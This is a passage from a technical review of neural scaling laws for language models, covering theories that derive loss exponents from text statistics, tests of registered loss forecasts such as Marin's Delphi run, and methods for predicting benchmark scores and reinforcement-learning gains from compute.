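When 1/v equals α+1, the exponent 1−v equals Michaud and colleagues' α/(α+1). But under general conditions Dębowski proves only an upper limit on each exponent. An estimate of v = 0.8, obtained by compressing large collections of text, gives limits of 0.20 for data and 0.25 for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues' exponents are below these limits, but those of the Chinchilla refit are above them. This may be because the estimate of v is too high for web text, because one of the assumptions fails, or because the refit's floor is too high, which would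 inflate its exponents. An upper limit can only rule out forecasts that are too steep, so it doesn't guarantee that the loss will keep falling.

The derivation also needs a steeper form of Zipf's law than some text shows. It requires the frequency exponent, 1/v, to exceed 1, but Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, measured exponents of 0.935 and 0.944 on two text collections. With an exponent below 1, the frequencies of an infinite vocabulary would add up to infinity, so the vocabulary must be finite. In their toy model, which predicts each word from the one before it, scaling with width then has a definite end, because the error due to limited width disappears once the width reaches the number of different words in the training data.

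Enoch and Dohmatob also point out that earlier analyses reached the same exponent, 1−v, from different causes. In some, the model has seen too few samples, and in another it has taken too few optimisation steps. More text would prolong the power law in the first case and longer training on the same text would do so in the second, but the exponent alone does not show which case applies.

### Predicting an exponent from the text itself

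Kernel theories assume fixed features, but language models learn their features during training. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) therefore started from the statistics of the text. They proposed that more data helps mainly by letting a model use tokens further back in the text.

The derivation begins with pairs of tokens n positions apart. Cagnetta and colleagues compared how often each possible pair occurs with how often it would occur by chance. They put the differences in a matrix and used its largest singular value to measure the strength of the correlation at distance n. This strength falls roughly as n^(−β), where β is unrelated to the Chinchilla exponent β.

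In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about D^(−1/2). A model can detect a real correlation only if it is stronger than this noise, which limits it to distances up to

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).

The other measured quantity is H_n, the entropy of the next token given the previous n. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it approaches the entropy rate as H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ). If a model makes good use of the last n* tokens and no use of earlier ones, its loss is about H_n at n = n*. Substituting the formula for n* gives

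L − H_∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)).

They tested this on TinyStories, a set of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, the formula gives an exponent of 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or 0.185. Ten times the data would extend the usable distance 3.7-fold and multiply the reducible loss by 0.65.

| Quantity | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
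| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Exponent fitted to the first 5 points of the loss curve, 95% interval | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Exponent fitted to the first 12 points (TinyStories) or 8 points (WikiText), 95% interval | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The formula has no free parameters, because neither γ nor β comes from fitting the curve of loss against data. Its predictions still agree well with the measurements, which is a stricter test than the other theories have passed on language. On TinyStories, though, the measured exponent drifts downwards as the fit includes larger datasets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the prediction to fail once the usable distance approaches the context length.

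A more detailed check used a separate loss curve for each number of preceding tokens, n. Multiplying the loss by n^γ and dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) made the curves fall almost on top of one another. For a Llama-style model on TinyStories, the curves lined up best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, below the measured range. A β of 0.65 would predict an exponent of 0.25, but that model's overall loss still agreed with 0.185, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

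Although the prediction has no free parameters, it still depends on some choices. On WikiText, the correlations follow one slope up to about 32 tokens apart and another beyond that, and the prediction uses the short-range slope. The WikiText value of γ comes from only three context lengths, because the losses at longer ones had not clearly converged. The fits also treat the whole loss as reducible, without subtracting an entropy rate. The predicted exponents are therefore comparable with Kaplan and colleagues' 0.095 for data, but not with the refit's 0.366, and their match with the measured exponents does not show whether the loss has a positive floor.

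These experiments were small. Most used a GPT-2-style model of about 98 million parameters, and the largest model used on WikiText had 600 million. The vocabulary had 8,192 tokens, and the GPT-2 runs took at most about two days on one GPU. Even with the largest datasets, the usable distance reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether their account holds for trillions of training tokens and context windows of 100,000 tokens or more.

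The power law persists only if the context window stays much longer than n* and the model quickly learns to use the tokens within reach. If the loss from using them badly falls as D^(−δ), the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). The measured δ was always larger than the predicted exponent for distances up to 12 tokens, so the second condition held there. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods.

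The theory also assumes that model size and compute are not the bottleneck, so it explains only the data penalty. Dębowski notes that nobody seems to have derived a scaling law for compute, the quantity that most long forecasts extrapolate.

### How far the relevant properties have been measured

A forecast that spans ten orders of magnitude of compute needs about five orders of magnitude more data. With WikiText's β, that would multiply the usable distance by about 460, from 30 tokens to 14,000. Both statistics would have to keep the same slope over that whole range.

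The evidence is better for entropy. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used Qwen and Llama models to measure how much each doubling of the context improves predictions in long documents. Subtracting one loss from another cancels the unknown entropy rate, so the method needs no assumption about it. The gains followed a power law over about three orders of magnitude in context length, with no plateau.

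Barenholtz (2026) isolated the effect of word order by comparing real context with the same words scrambled, in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*. Across ten collections of text and speech from six language families, the benefit of each additional token fell roughly as 1/distance, out to about 1,000 tokens. When the benefit was measured in nats, the exponent averaged 1.18, which corresponds to a γ of 0.18 for the part of the gain that depends on word order.

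*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* attributes the slow, steady decline in entropy to a reader becoming less uncertain about the grammar that produced the text, though such a decline can have other explanations.

Correlations vary more between texts. Scheibner and colleagues measured how much information one character carries about another some distance away. On C4, this information fell with an exponent of only 0.12 over at least two orders of magnitude in distance, while on Wikipedia it seemed to drop more abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters. For weak correlations, the information is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation, so the C4 figure corresponds to a β of about 0.06. Combined with WikiText's γ, that would give a data exponent above 2, far steeper than any measured for language models. This comparison is loose because it mixes characters on C4 with tokens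 on WikiText. But if token correlations behave at all similarly, the formula must stop applying at long range, and something else must limit how fast the model learns.

| Theory | Property it depends on | Range measured in text | What would end the power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data manifold | dimension of the data | a lower limit, from GPT-type models | reaching the entropy of the data, or thin extra dimensions |
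| Discrete skills | frequencies of skills | ranks 100 to 1,000, in one small model | running out of skills |
| Zipf's law to neural scaling | frequencies of words | vocabularies of about 33,000 and 50,000 | running out of new words or facts |
| Correlations and entropy | how fast both fall with distance | correlations to 32 tokens on WikiText and 200 on TinyStories; entropy over about three orders | a change in either slope, a short context window, or slow learning within it |

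Each theory attributes the power law to some property, and supports extending the curve only as far as that property has been measured. None of these measurements covers the range needed for a forecast across ten orders of magnitude. The property may also not be the cause of the power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found power-law learning curves on random walks, which have no power law built into them. The exponent also depends on the body of text, and was 0.185 for one and 0.141 for another.

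The slope could also become steeper. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that some undiscovered architecture might learn natural text from less data than their account allows, as convolutional networks did with simple artificial languages.

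## Forecasts tested against larger training runs

The most direct evidence about extrapolation comes from teams that used small models to forecast a large model's loss, then trained the large model and checked the forecast. The forecasts in published comparisons were mostly accurate, but each comparison covers only a few orders of magnitude, and few of the teams announced their forecasts beforehand.

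### The record so far

The best-known case is GPT-4. OpenAI's 2023 technical report describes fitting a power law with an irreducible loss term to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI used the curve to predict GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The team made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and published it together with the outcome. GPT-4 lies on the curve in the published chart, but the report gives no percentage error.

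In 2024, Samir Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and predicted the loss of two large runs from experiments that used 300 times less compute. One run was close to compute-optimal, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens. The other trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 900 billion tokens, about 32 times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters.

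Meta extrapolated further in planning Llama 3. Its scaling experiments used at most 10^22 FLOP per run, while its largest model used 3.8 × 10^25. Meta calculated an optimal size of 402 billion parameters from the fit and trained a model with 405 billion. This match doesn't test the extrapolation, because Meta chose the size based on the fit and trained no model of another size at the same budget. Meta also forecast the model's score on one benchmark, and the forecast was slightly too low.

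Marin registers its forecasts, meaning it publishes them before the results are in. Besides Delphi, it has registered a loss for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, forecast a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reported that the run landed within 1% of that forecast. According to a one-line summary published with Liang's post, the run beat its forecast, which, combined with Hall's figure, would put the final loss between 2.23 and 2.25.

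In *Predict before you train*, a particle physics study, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small models that classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. To test the fit, they then trained five larger models, the largest with 113 times the compute of any fitted run.

| Forecast | Distance past the fit | Timing | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4's loss on code | 10,000 times (4 orders) | early in the run; published afterwards | no figure; on the curve in the chart |
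| Gadre and colleagues, loss of two models | 300 times (2.5 orders) | not registered | small |
| Meta, Llama 3's score on one benchmark | 3,800 times (3.6 orders) | published afterwards | slightly too low |
| marin-community, loss of the largest Delphi model | about 300 times (2.4 to 2.5 orders) | registered | 0.2% |
| Hall, loss of the mixture-of-experts model | not stated | registered | within 1% |
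| Uslu and colleagues, loss of five jet models | 5 to 113 times (up to 2.1 orders) | before training; published afterwards | 0.02% to 0.66% |

### Delphi

Delphi is the best documented of these tests. It starts from a recipe that turns any compute budget into a complete model configuration. The team used it to train 81 models at seven budgets, varying the model size at each. According to *Ambiguous Fits*, which reused the runs, the budgets ranged from 3.28 × 10^18 to 3.64 × 10^20 FLOP. The team left seven larger runs, up to 10^23 FLOP, out of the fit. Some of these repeat the same configuration with a different random seed.

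Most of the set-up stayed the same at every scale. All the models use the Qwen 3 architecture, the Llama 3 tokenizer and a context of 4,096 tokens, and they train on one mixture of web text, code and mathematics. The learning rate always rises for the first 10% of training and falls to zero over the last 20%. The model cards for one of the sweep runs and for the largest model, Marin's *About Delphi*, show what changed:

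| | Sweep run at 3 × 10^20 FLOP | Test run at 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.7 billion | 25 billion |
| Training tokens | 7 billion | 628 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1 | 25 |
| Width and layers | 3,328 and 33 | 5,376 and 51 |
| Tokens per training step | 131,000 | 8.4 million |

The sweep run in the table was deliberately given far too little text for its model size. Runs like this show where the loss starts to rise on either side of the best model size.

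Two parts of the recipe are meant to keep training settings suitable as models grow. The optimiser, AdamH, holds the overall size of each weight matrix at its starting value, which removes the need for weight decay and leaves one less setting to tune. A formula sets the learning rate, replacing a new search at each scale. The formula includes the factor (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest run, this factor is 0.19, before the formula's other adjustments.

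The registered forecast was for the final loss of the largest run. The team also forecast benchmark scores, which required the further step of predicting ability from loss. The recipe fixed nearly everything except scale and the settings tied to it by a rule, so the test shows that the loss stayed on its curve when only those changed. It doesn't show what would happen with a new architecture or different data.

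### What an error of 0.2% amounts to

The Delphi cards give the error but not the loss, so this calculation uses the Chinchilla constants in place of Delphi's own. At 10^23 FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, the refitted constants give a total loss of 2.03 nats, of which 0.215 is reducible. An error of 0.2% is then 0.004 nats, or 1.9% of the reducible loss, which is equivalent to a change of about 11% in compute. With the original constants, the last two figures are 1.3% and 9%.

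The compute figure barely depends on the floor, because for small errors it equals the error in nats divided by the slope of the loss against ln C. That slope can be measured fairly directly from training runs.

Between the top of Delphi's ladder and the test run, the Chinchilla curves fall by about 0.4 nats, so the forecast's error of 0.004 nats is roughly 1% of the predicted improvement, which is still very accurate. The error is also half the seed noise of 0.008 nats measured in a 300-million-parameter model, so unless noise shrinks a lot with scale, repeating the test run with a different seed could easily have produced a larger error.

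The particle-physics result looks less impressive by this standard. The five measured losses range from 0.786 down to 0.758, so guessing 0.772 for every model would have been within 2% each time. The law predicted a fall of 0.024 from the smallest model to the largest, and the actual fall was 0.028. All five models had processed the same amount of data, about 2.8 passes over a billion jets, so only the parameter penalty differed between them, and it makes up 3% to 6% of the predicted loss. The floor remained unknown, since values from 0 to about 0.2 fitted almost equally well. The forecast still succeeded because the choice of floor made little difference over two orders of magnitude.

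For the mixture-of-experts model, a forecast error of a full 1% would correspond to a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7 in compute on the Chinchilla curves. The change of recipe mattered more. Hall estimates the new recipe's theoretical speedup over Delphi's at 6.7 times, and the team achieved 3.6 times on its hardware. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, 6.7 times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.06 nats, which is fifteen times Delphi's forecast error. A forecast that is accurate for one recipe can therefore be a poor guide to the loss achievable with the same compute a few months later, once the recipe has changed.

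### An accurate forecast from an ambiguous ladder

Delphi's success seems to conflict with *Ambiguous Fits*, which found that equally good fits to the same ladder disagree widely. *Ambiguous Fits* fitted the same small runs as Delphi and held out the same large ones, so the data can't explain the difference. The targets were also similar, since the curves in *Ambiguous Fits* assume 20 tokens per parameter and the largest Delphi model was trained on 25.

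Part of the apparent conflict comes from the units. The disagreement was a factor of 14 to 146 in compute across four ladders, whereas Delphi's error is a percentage of loss. Near 10^23 FLOP on the refitted Chinchilla curve, a factor of 14 in compute corresponds to about 0.1 nats, or 5% of the loss, and a factor of 146 corresponds to about 10%. Even when measured in loss, the range of possible forecasts is 25 to 50 times as wide as Delphi's error.

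The rest depends on how each team chose its curves. *Ambiguous Fits* searched for the most extreme forecasts among all the acceptable fits, without estimating how likely each was. Delphi's team had to pick one curve. Picking a forecast at random from a range 5% wide centred on the true loss would have given it about a 1 in 12 chance of landing within 0.2% of that loss, or 1 in 25 if the range were 10% wide. The best fit is probably more informative than the full range suggests, although one success is weak evidence for that.

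The formula may also have helped. *Ambiguous Fits* used the five-constant law, which has separate penalties for parameters and data. A forecast for a compute-optimal model needs only a three-constant law in compute, fitted to the best loss at each budget. The Delphi card describes a law that predicts the larger models from the smaller ones, but doesn't give its formula. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, which covers further training of the Delphi models on mathematics, uses a three-constant law in compute over the same range of budgets. A three-constant law can also be ambiguous, as the synthetic ten-run example showed.

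Both results can therefore be right. The ladder was consistent with very different forecasts, and the team chose a good one. Comparing every near-best curve with the seven held-out runs would test this directly by showing how many curves the new data rule out.

### Which forecasts get published, and which recipes survive

If a dozen teams made forecasts and only the luckiest published, readers should also expect to see a result that had one chance in twelve of happening by luck. A company that misses its forecast has little reason to publish it. OpenAI and Meta both published after they knew the outcome, and nobody outside the companies knows how many other forecasts they made.

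The error in Kaplan and colleagues' allocation rule became public because another laboratory trained the models needed to check it. A laboratory that found an error in its own unpublished scaling ladder would more likely correct it without announcing it.

Registering forecasts removes this bias for the team that does it, because everyone can see a miss. So far, two registered forecasts have been tested, both from Marin. If the two results are independent and both count as successes, a true success rate of only 22% would still produce two successes about 5% of the time. Marin also chose which runs to register, and a team is more likely to register a forecast when its recipe has been working well.

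A third registered forecast covers a much larger model, with 535 billion parameters (23 billion active) and 18 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, 25 times that of the earlier mixture-of-experts run. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the team publicly predicted the model's final score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from many sources. In early September, about two weeks into training, Hall wrote that the run was matching predictions.

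Pretraining ended on 5 November. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, lists two changes to the data mixture during the run and two extensions of the context length, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. The final score will therefore test both the scaling law and how well the forecast allowed for these changes. It also depends on a second extrapolation, because the learning rate came from a separate power law, fitted as a function of training tokens and model width.

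Selection affects recipes as well as forecasts. Developers test many designs on small models and keep those whose losses fall steadily with scale. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a scaling-focused framework for making such decisions in pretraining. This is sensible engineering, but the published curves come from recipes chosen for their steady scaling, so their smoothness is partly a result of that selection.

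According to Marin's retrospective on an earlier 32-billion-parameter model, the team reused a data mixture and training schedule that had worked well at 8 billion parameters. Most of this transferred, but the loss became unstable after 70,000 to 80,000 steps, and the team had to change the recipe partway through. The smooth loss curve at 8 billion parameters had not indicated this problem. The later success of Delphi's recipe shows that a team can design for predictability, at least over the few orders of magnitude where it can train models and discard the recipes that fail.

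### How small the fitted runs can be

Lourie and colleagues cite a survey that found scaling laws unreliable when fitted to models with 100 million parameters or fewer, but they attribute most of this unreliability to poor tuning. They fitted laws to their own small models and tested them on a model with 268 million parameters, about eight times the size of the largest model in the fit. Lowering the learning rate during training cut the squared error of the test forecast by 98%. Tuning the settings separately for each combination of parameter count and data size halved that error.

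Lourie and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions in hyperparameter space still affect the loss near its best value, and found that this number fell towards one as models grew. Larger models are therefore easier to tune, so giving every model the same modest amount of tuning leaves the small ones further from their best loss. This makes the fitted line too steep and the forecast for a large model too optimistic.

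Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors, even after thorough tuning. They recommend using small experiments mainly to understand how a design behaves as models grow. They used theirs to decide where to put a transformer's normalization layers, and found that placing them before each block works better as models get larger.

The successful forecasts don't establish a clear minimum size for the models used to fit them. Gadre and colleagues' models started at 11 million parameters, and the jet models at 360,000. Delphi's larger compute budgets correspond to models of about 170 million to 1.7 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, so its accuracy is little evidence about forecasts fitted only to smaller models.

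The largest fitted runs affect a forecast's accuracy more than the smallest ones. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets readers remove the largest runs and see the forecasts for 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP get worse. If they remove more, the fit breaks down. The straight-line variance formula gives a similar result for pretraining. If Delphi's seven budgets are evenly spaced and the floor is known, dropping the largest budget raises the standard error at 10^23 FLOP by about 26%, while dropping the smallest raises it by 16%. A team worried that its smallest runs lie off the line therefore loses fairly little precision by leaving them out.

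### The longest distances tested

Caballero and colleagues' fit to GPT-4's loss extrapolates the farthest, just over five orders of magnitude, but they made it after OpenAI had published that loss. OpenAI's own forecast covered four orders of magnitude. Delphi's forecast covered the longest distance of any registered forecast with a published distance and error, at 2.4 or 2.5 orders of magnitude depending on how the compute is rounded. Extrapolating from the top of Delphi's ladder to 10^30 FLOP would cover 9.4 orders of magnitude, nearly four times as far as Delphi's forecast, and extrapolating to 10^40 FLOP would cover 19.4.

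A series of accurate short-range forecasts doesn't show that a long-range forecast would be accurate. After each large run, developers can refit the curve and retune or replace the training recipe, so the next forecast starts from new information. A single forecast across ten orders of magnitude is made without these corrections.

A successful test narrows the possibilities if the formula is right. For example, two curves can agree exactly at 10^20 and 10^23 FLOP even though one has the refitted Chinchilla floor of 1.82 nats and the other has a floor of 1.70. They differ by 0.018 nats halfway between those points on a logarithmic axis, and by 0.11 at Delphi's smallest budget. Runs across the whole range could distinguish the two floors, but a series of runs ending at 10^20 FLOP would struggle to. Ruling out one curve matters for forecasts at 10^31 FLOP, where the two are 0.10 nats apart.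 But this calculation assumes that a single power law with a floor holds from 10^18 to 10^31 FLOP, and no registered test has gone beyond the first six or seven of those thirteen orders of magnitude.

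## From predicted loss to predicted ability

Delphi's team predicted the loss of its largest model to within 0.2%, but nobody can tell from a loss of 2 nats per token whether a model can write a working program. One way to interpret the loss is to estimate how hard it would be to tell the model's text from human text. Most researchers instead try to relate loss, or a closely related measure, to benchmark scores.

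### Two steps from compute to a score

Delphi's team also forecast scores on three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice academic questions), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GSM8K (school-level math word problems). Small models score near chance on such tests, so their scores show almost no trend to extrapolate. The marin-community model card describes a two-step method that avoids this problem.

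The first step fits a scaling law to a smooth score that improves even in small models. For multiple-choice tests like MMLU, the score is the log probability the model gives each choice. For tests like HumanEval and GSM8K, where the model writes its own answer, it is a loss in bits per byte.

The second step converts the smooth score s into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(s − s₀))).

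Here b is the score from guessing, a is the distance from there to the top of the curve, s₀ is the midpoint and k sets the steepness. Delphi's small models sit almost entirely on the flat bottom of this curve, so the team fitted it to an outside pool of models.

Suppose a test has four choices per question and k(s − s₀) rises by 2 with every tenfold increase in compute. Accuracy then rises from 26% to 34%, 62% and 91% over three such increases. At the sigmoid's midpoint, an error equivalent to 11% in compute, about the size of Delphi's error on loss, moves the forecast by only 1.7 percentage points. But if the outside models reach the midpoint half an order of magnitude earlier or later than Delphi's would, the forecast is off by 17 points. Borrowing the sigmoid is therefore riskier than extrapolating the loss. The card gives the error of the loss forecast but not the errors of the three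 benchmark forecasts.

### Jumps that come from the metric

A score can stay near zero for several orders of magnitude and then shoot up while the model improves steadily. Consider a question whose answer is ten tokens long, marked right only if every token is right. If the loss on those tokens falls as a power law with an exponent of 0.25, starting from 0.8 nats, the results are:

| Training compute | Typical probability of each right token | Chance that all ten are right |
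|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10^21 FLOP | 64% | 1% |
| 10^22 FLOP | 78% | 8% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 87% | 24% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 92% | 45% |

Someone who saw only the last column up to 10^21 FLOP might conclude that models can't do the task. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many abilities seem to appear suddenly only because of the metric used, and that a smoother metric removes the jump.

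Changing the metric doesn't always remove a sudden jump in performance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) note in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that some breakthroughs persist under other metrics. In Caballero and colleagues' addition task, the loss itself dropped sharply, so no smoother score could have removed the jump.

Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty, which Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) studied in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. Accuracy depends on whether the right choice beats a few specific wrong ones, so a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong choices too. A model might raise the right choice from 30% to 40% and still go from correct to incorrect because one wrong choice rose from 25% to 45%. In their tests, each step in converting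 the model's raw probabilities to accuracy weakened the statistical relationship with scale.

### Fitting accuracy to compute directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, drop the intermediate score. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they fit

−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. If a model scores 50% and α is 0.2, a value chosen for illustration, ten times the compute raises the score to 65% and a thousand times raises it to 84%.

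Krajewski and colleagues don't explain why the formula works, but the ten-token example fits it exactly. The log of the chance of getting all ten tokens right is ten times the log of the chance of getting one right, so if either follows a power law, both do. A real benchmark averages over many questions of different lengths and difficulty, so the match is no longer exact.

They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the law to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Then they predicted scores on twelve benchmarks for runs with up to 6.7 times the compute.

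| Method | Average relative error on larger runs | Fit to the smaller runs (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | 2.0% | 0.986 |
| Direct law with one break | 2.7% | 0.993 |
| Two steps, sigmoid | 6.4% | 0.974 |
| Two steps, straight line | 6.7% | 0.943 |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the gap to errors compounding across the two steps. That is plausible, but the two-step methods also fitted the smaller runs worse on average than the direct laws did, so part of the gap may come from a poor second curve. A separate breakdown by benchmark gives the direct power law a larger average error, 4.7%. Its misses range from 0.5 percentage points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K.

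The direct law was fitted only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, so it can't predict when a model will start scoring above chance. The law also depends on the training data. Similar models trained only on C4's web text scored at chance on code and mathematics, however much compute they used.

The main formula assumes that unlimited compute brings perfect accuracy. Benchmarks contain ambiguous and mislabelled questions, so the real ceiling is usually lower, and an appendix gives a version of the formula that allows for this. The ceiling matters little when extrapolating over a factor of 6.7 in compute, but over ten orders of magnitude almost any rising curve reaches the top of the benchmark. The forecast then gives no information about abilities that the benchmark is too easy to measure.

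### How often scores follow a simple curve

Krajewski and colleagues' success on twelve popular benchmarks seems hard to reconcile with what Lourie, Hu and Cho found. They re-examined 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models, and found that only 18 (39%) showed scores that improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden rise.

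The 39% reflects a strict standard, under which a task passed only if its score was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A sudden rise that a sigmoid could describe therefore counted as irregular. Sigmoids help little in forecasting such a rise, though, because the flat part barely constrains where the rise will begin. Many of Gadre and colleagues' models were also small, and some tasks that looked trendless might show a trend in larger models.

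The details of a test can also change the result. A second study included ten of the same tasks, and three of them gave different results there. On CommonsenseQA, scores went up and down in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. The text used to measure loss mattered too. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, models trained on C4 and models trained on another dataset followed the same curve when loss was measured on web text. When loss was measured on programming languages, the C4 models seemed to get much better scores at the same loss.

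More recent work suggests that loss predicts ability better when the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper on small-scale experiments relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. This finding is very useful for comparing designs, but much less useful for predicting the results of a 10^30 FLOP run. Such a run would need about six times the effective stock of public text, so it could not use the same data as current models.

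In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu and colleagues tested the second step, from loss to score, on its own by giving the sigmoid the true loss. Their neural network still predicted scores better. A version of the network that was given only the model's earlier scores, and no losses, also beat the sigmoid on nine of ten standard benchmarks, which is stronger evidence against using loss to predict ability. On HellaSwag, this version's error was 0.9 points, compared with 4.0 for the sigmoid.

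The network learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. It also worked on unfamiliar models, including one with 7 billion parameters that was not a pure transformer, while the sigmoid's error on unfamiliar models was about four times its error on familiar ones. But the network needs scores from the first 20% of a run to forecast the rest, so it can help a team decide whether to continue a run but can't forecast one before it starts.

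### The best score for a given amount of compute

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually train it further to follow instructions or solve problems, and models with the same pretraining compute can end up with very different scores. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate a capability boundary, the score that 98% of models with a given pretraining compute don't exceed. They modeled the boundary as a sigmoid in log compute, fitted it to the scores of thousands of open models on six benchmarks, and then checked whether 98% of models from the next few months scored below it.

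On four of the six benchmarks, the share stayed within two percentage points of the target. The main exception was a set of hard competition mathematics problems, where newer models kept exceeding the old boundary. Among the latest models, the boundary rose mostly at the high-compute end. Models with the same pretraining compute had more mathematical ability than before, which a fixed curve from compute to score cannot represent.

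The sigmoid boundary's stability on the other four benchmarks is weaker evidence than it sounds. Averaged over all six, the boundary missed its target share by 2.2 points, but a flat boundary that did not vary with compute missed by only 3.6. The checks also covered only the earlier models' compute range, so they tested whether the boundary lasts over time but not whether it extends to larger runs.

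The boundary also moves when model size is held fixed. For models with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score on the mathematics problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data, which run from 2022 to March 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Longer pretraining may explain part of the rise, since only the number of parameters is fixed. Much of the rest probably came after pretraining. Freshly pretrained models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and instruction following.

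### Training by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, this way took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for its pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models.

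Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring what such training buys. They fitted the pass rate R on held-out mathematics problems with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is now the compute for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises with compute. B was about 2 in one set of experiments, which means that going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes only nine times the compute. Under a pretraining power law, by contrast, small improvements continue over many orders of magnitude of compute.

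The curve was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and extrapolated to 100,000. For a larger model, the extrapolation went from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Both runs followed the forecast closely, but these are extrapolations by factors of only 2 and 2.8, less than half an order of magnitude.

The ceiling also varied with the training recipe. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the margin of about 0.02 that Khatri and colleagues found by repeating runs. Larger batches, longer answers and a larger base model raised it too. A fitted ceiling therefore applies only to the recipe it was fitted to, much as a fitted floor does in pretraining. It may not be the limit of that recipe either, since *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows mathematically that the sigmoid's upper level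 need not equal the reward that training approaches.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, connected the two stages. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Most of their runs ended well before the plateau, which made the ceiling impossible to estimate, so they used a straight line in log compute:

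R = f(L) + g(N, T)·(log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref).

L is the pretraining loss, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The first term gives the score when C_RL equals C_ref, and g is the gain in score from each further tenfold increase in C_RL.

This partly supports forecasts based on loss. When Shen and colleagues compared models given the same amount of reinforcement learning, the ranking by pretraining loss almost perfectly matched the ranking by score, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, showed the same pattern. But a forecast from loss alone leaves out the second term, whose size depends on both C_RL and the amount of pretraining data.

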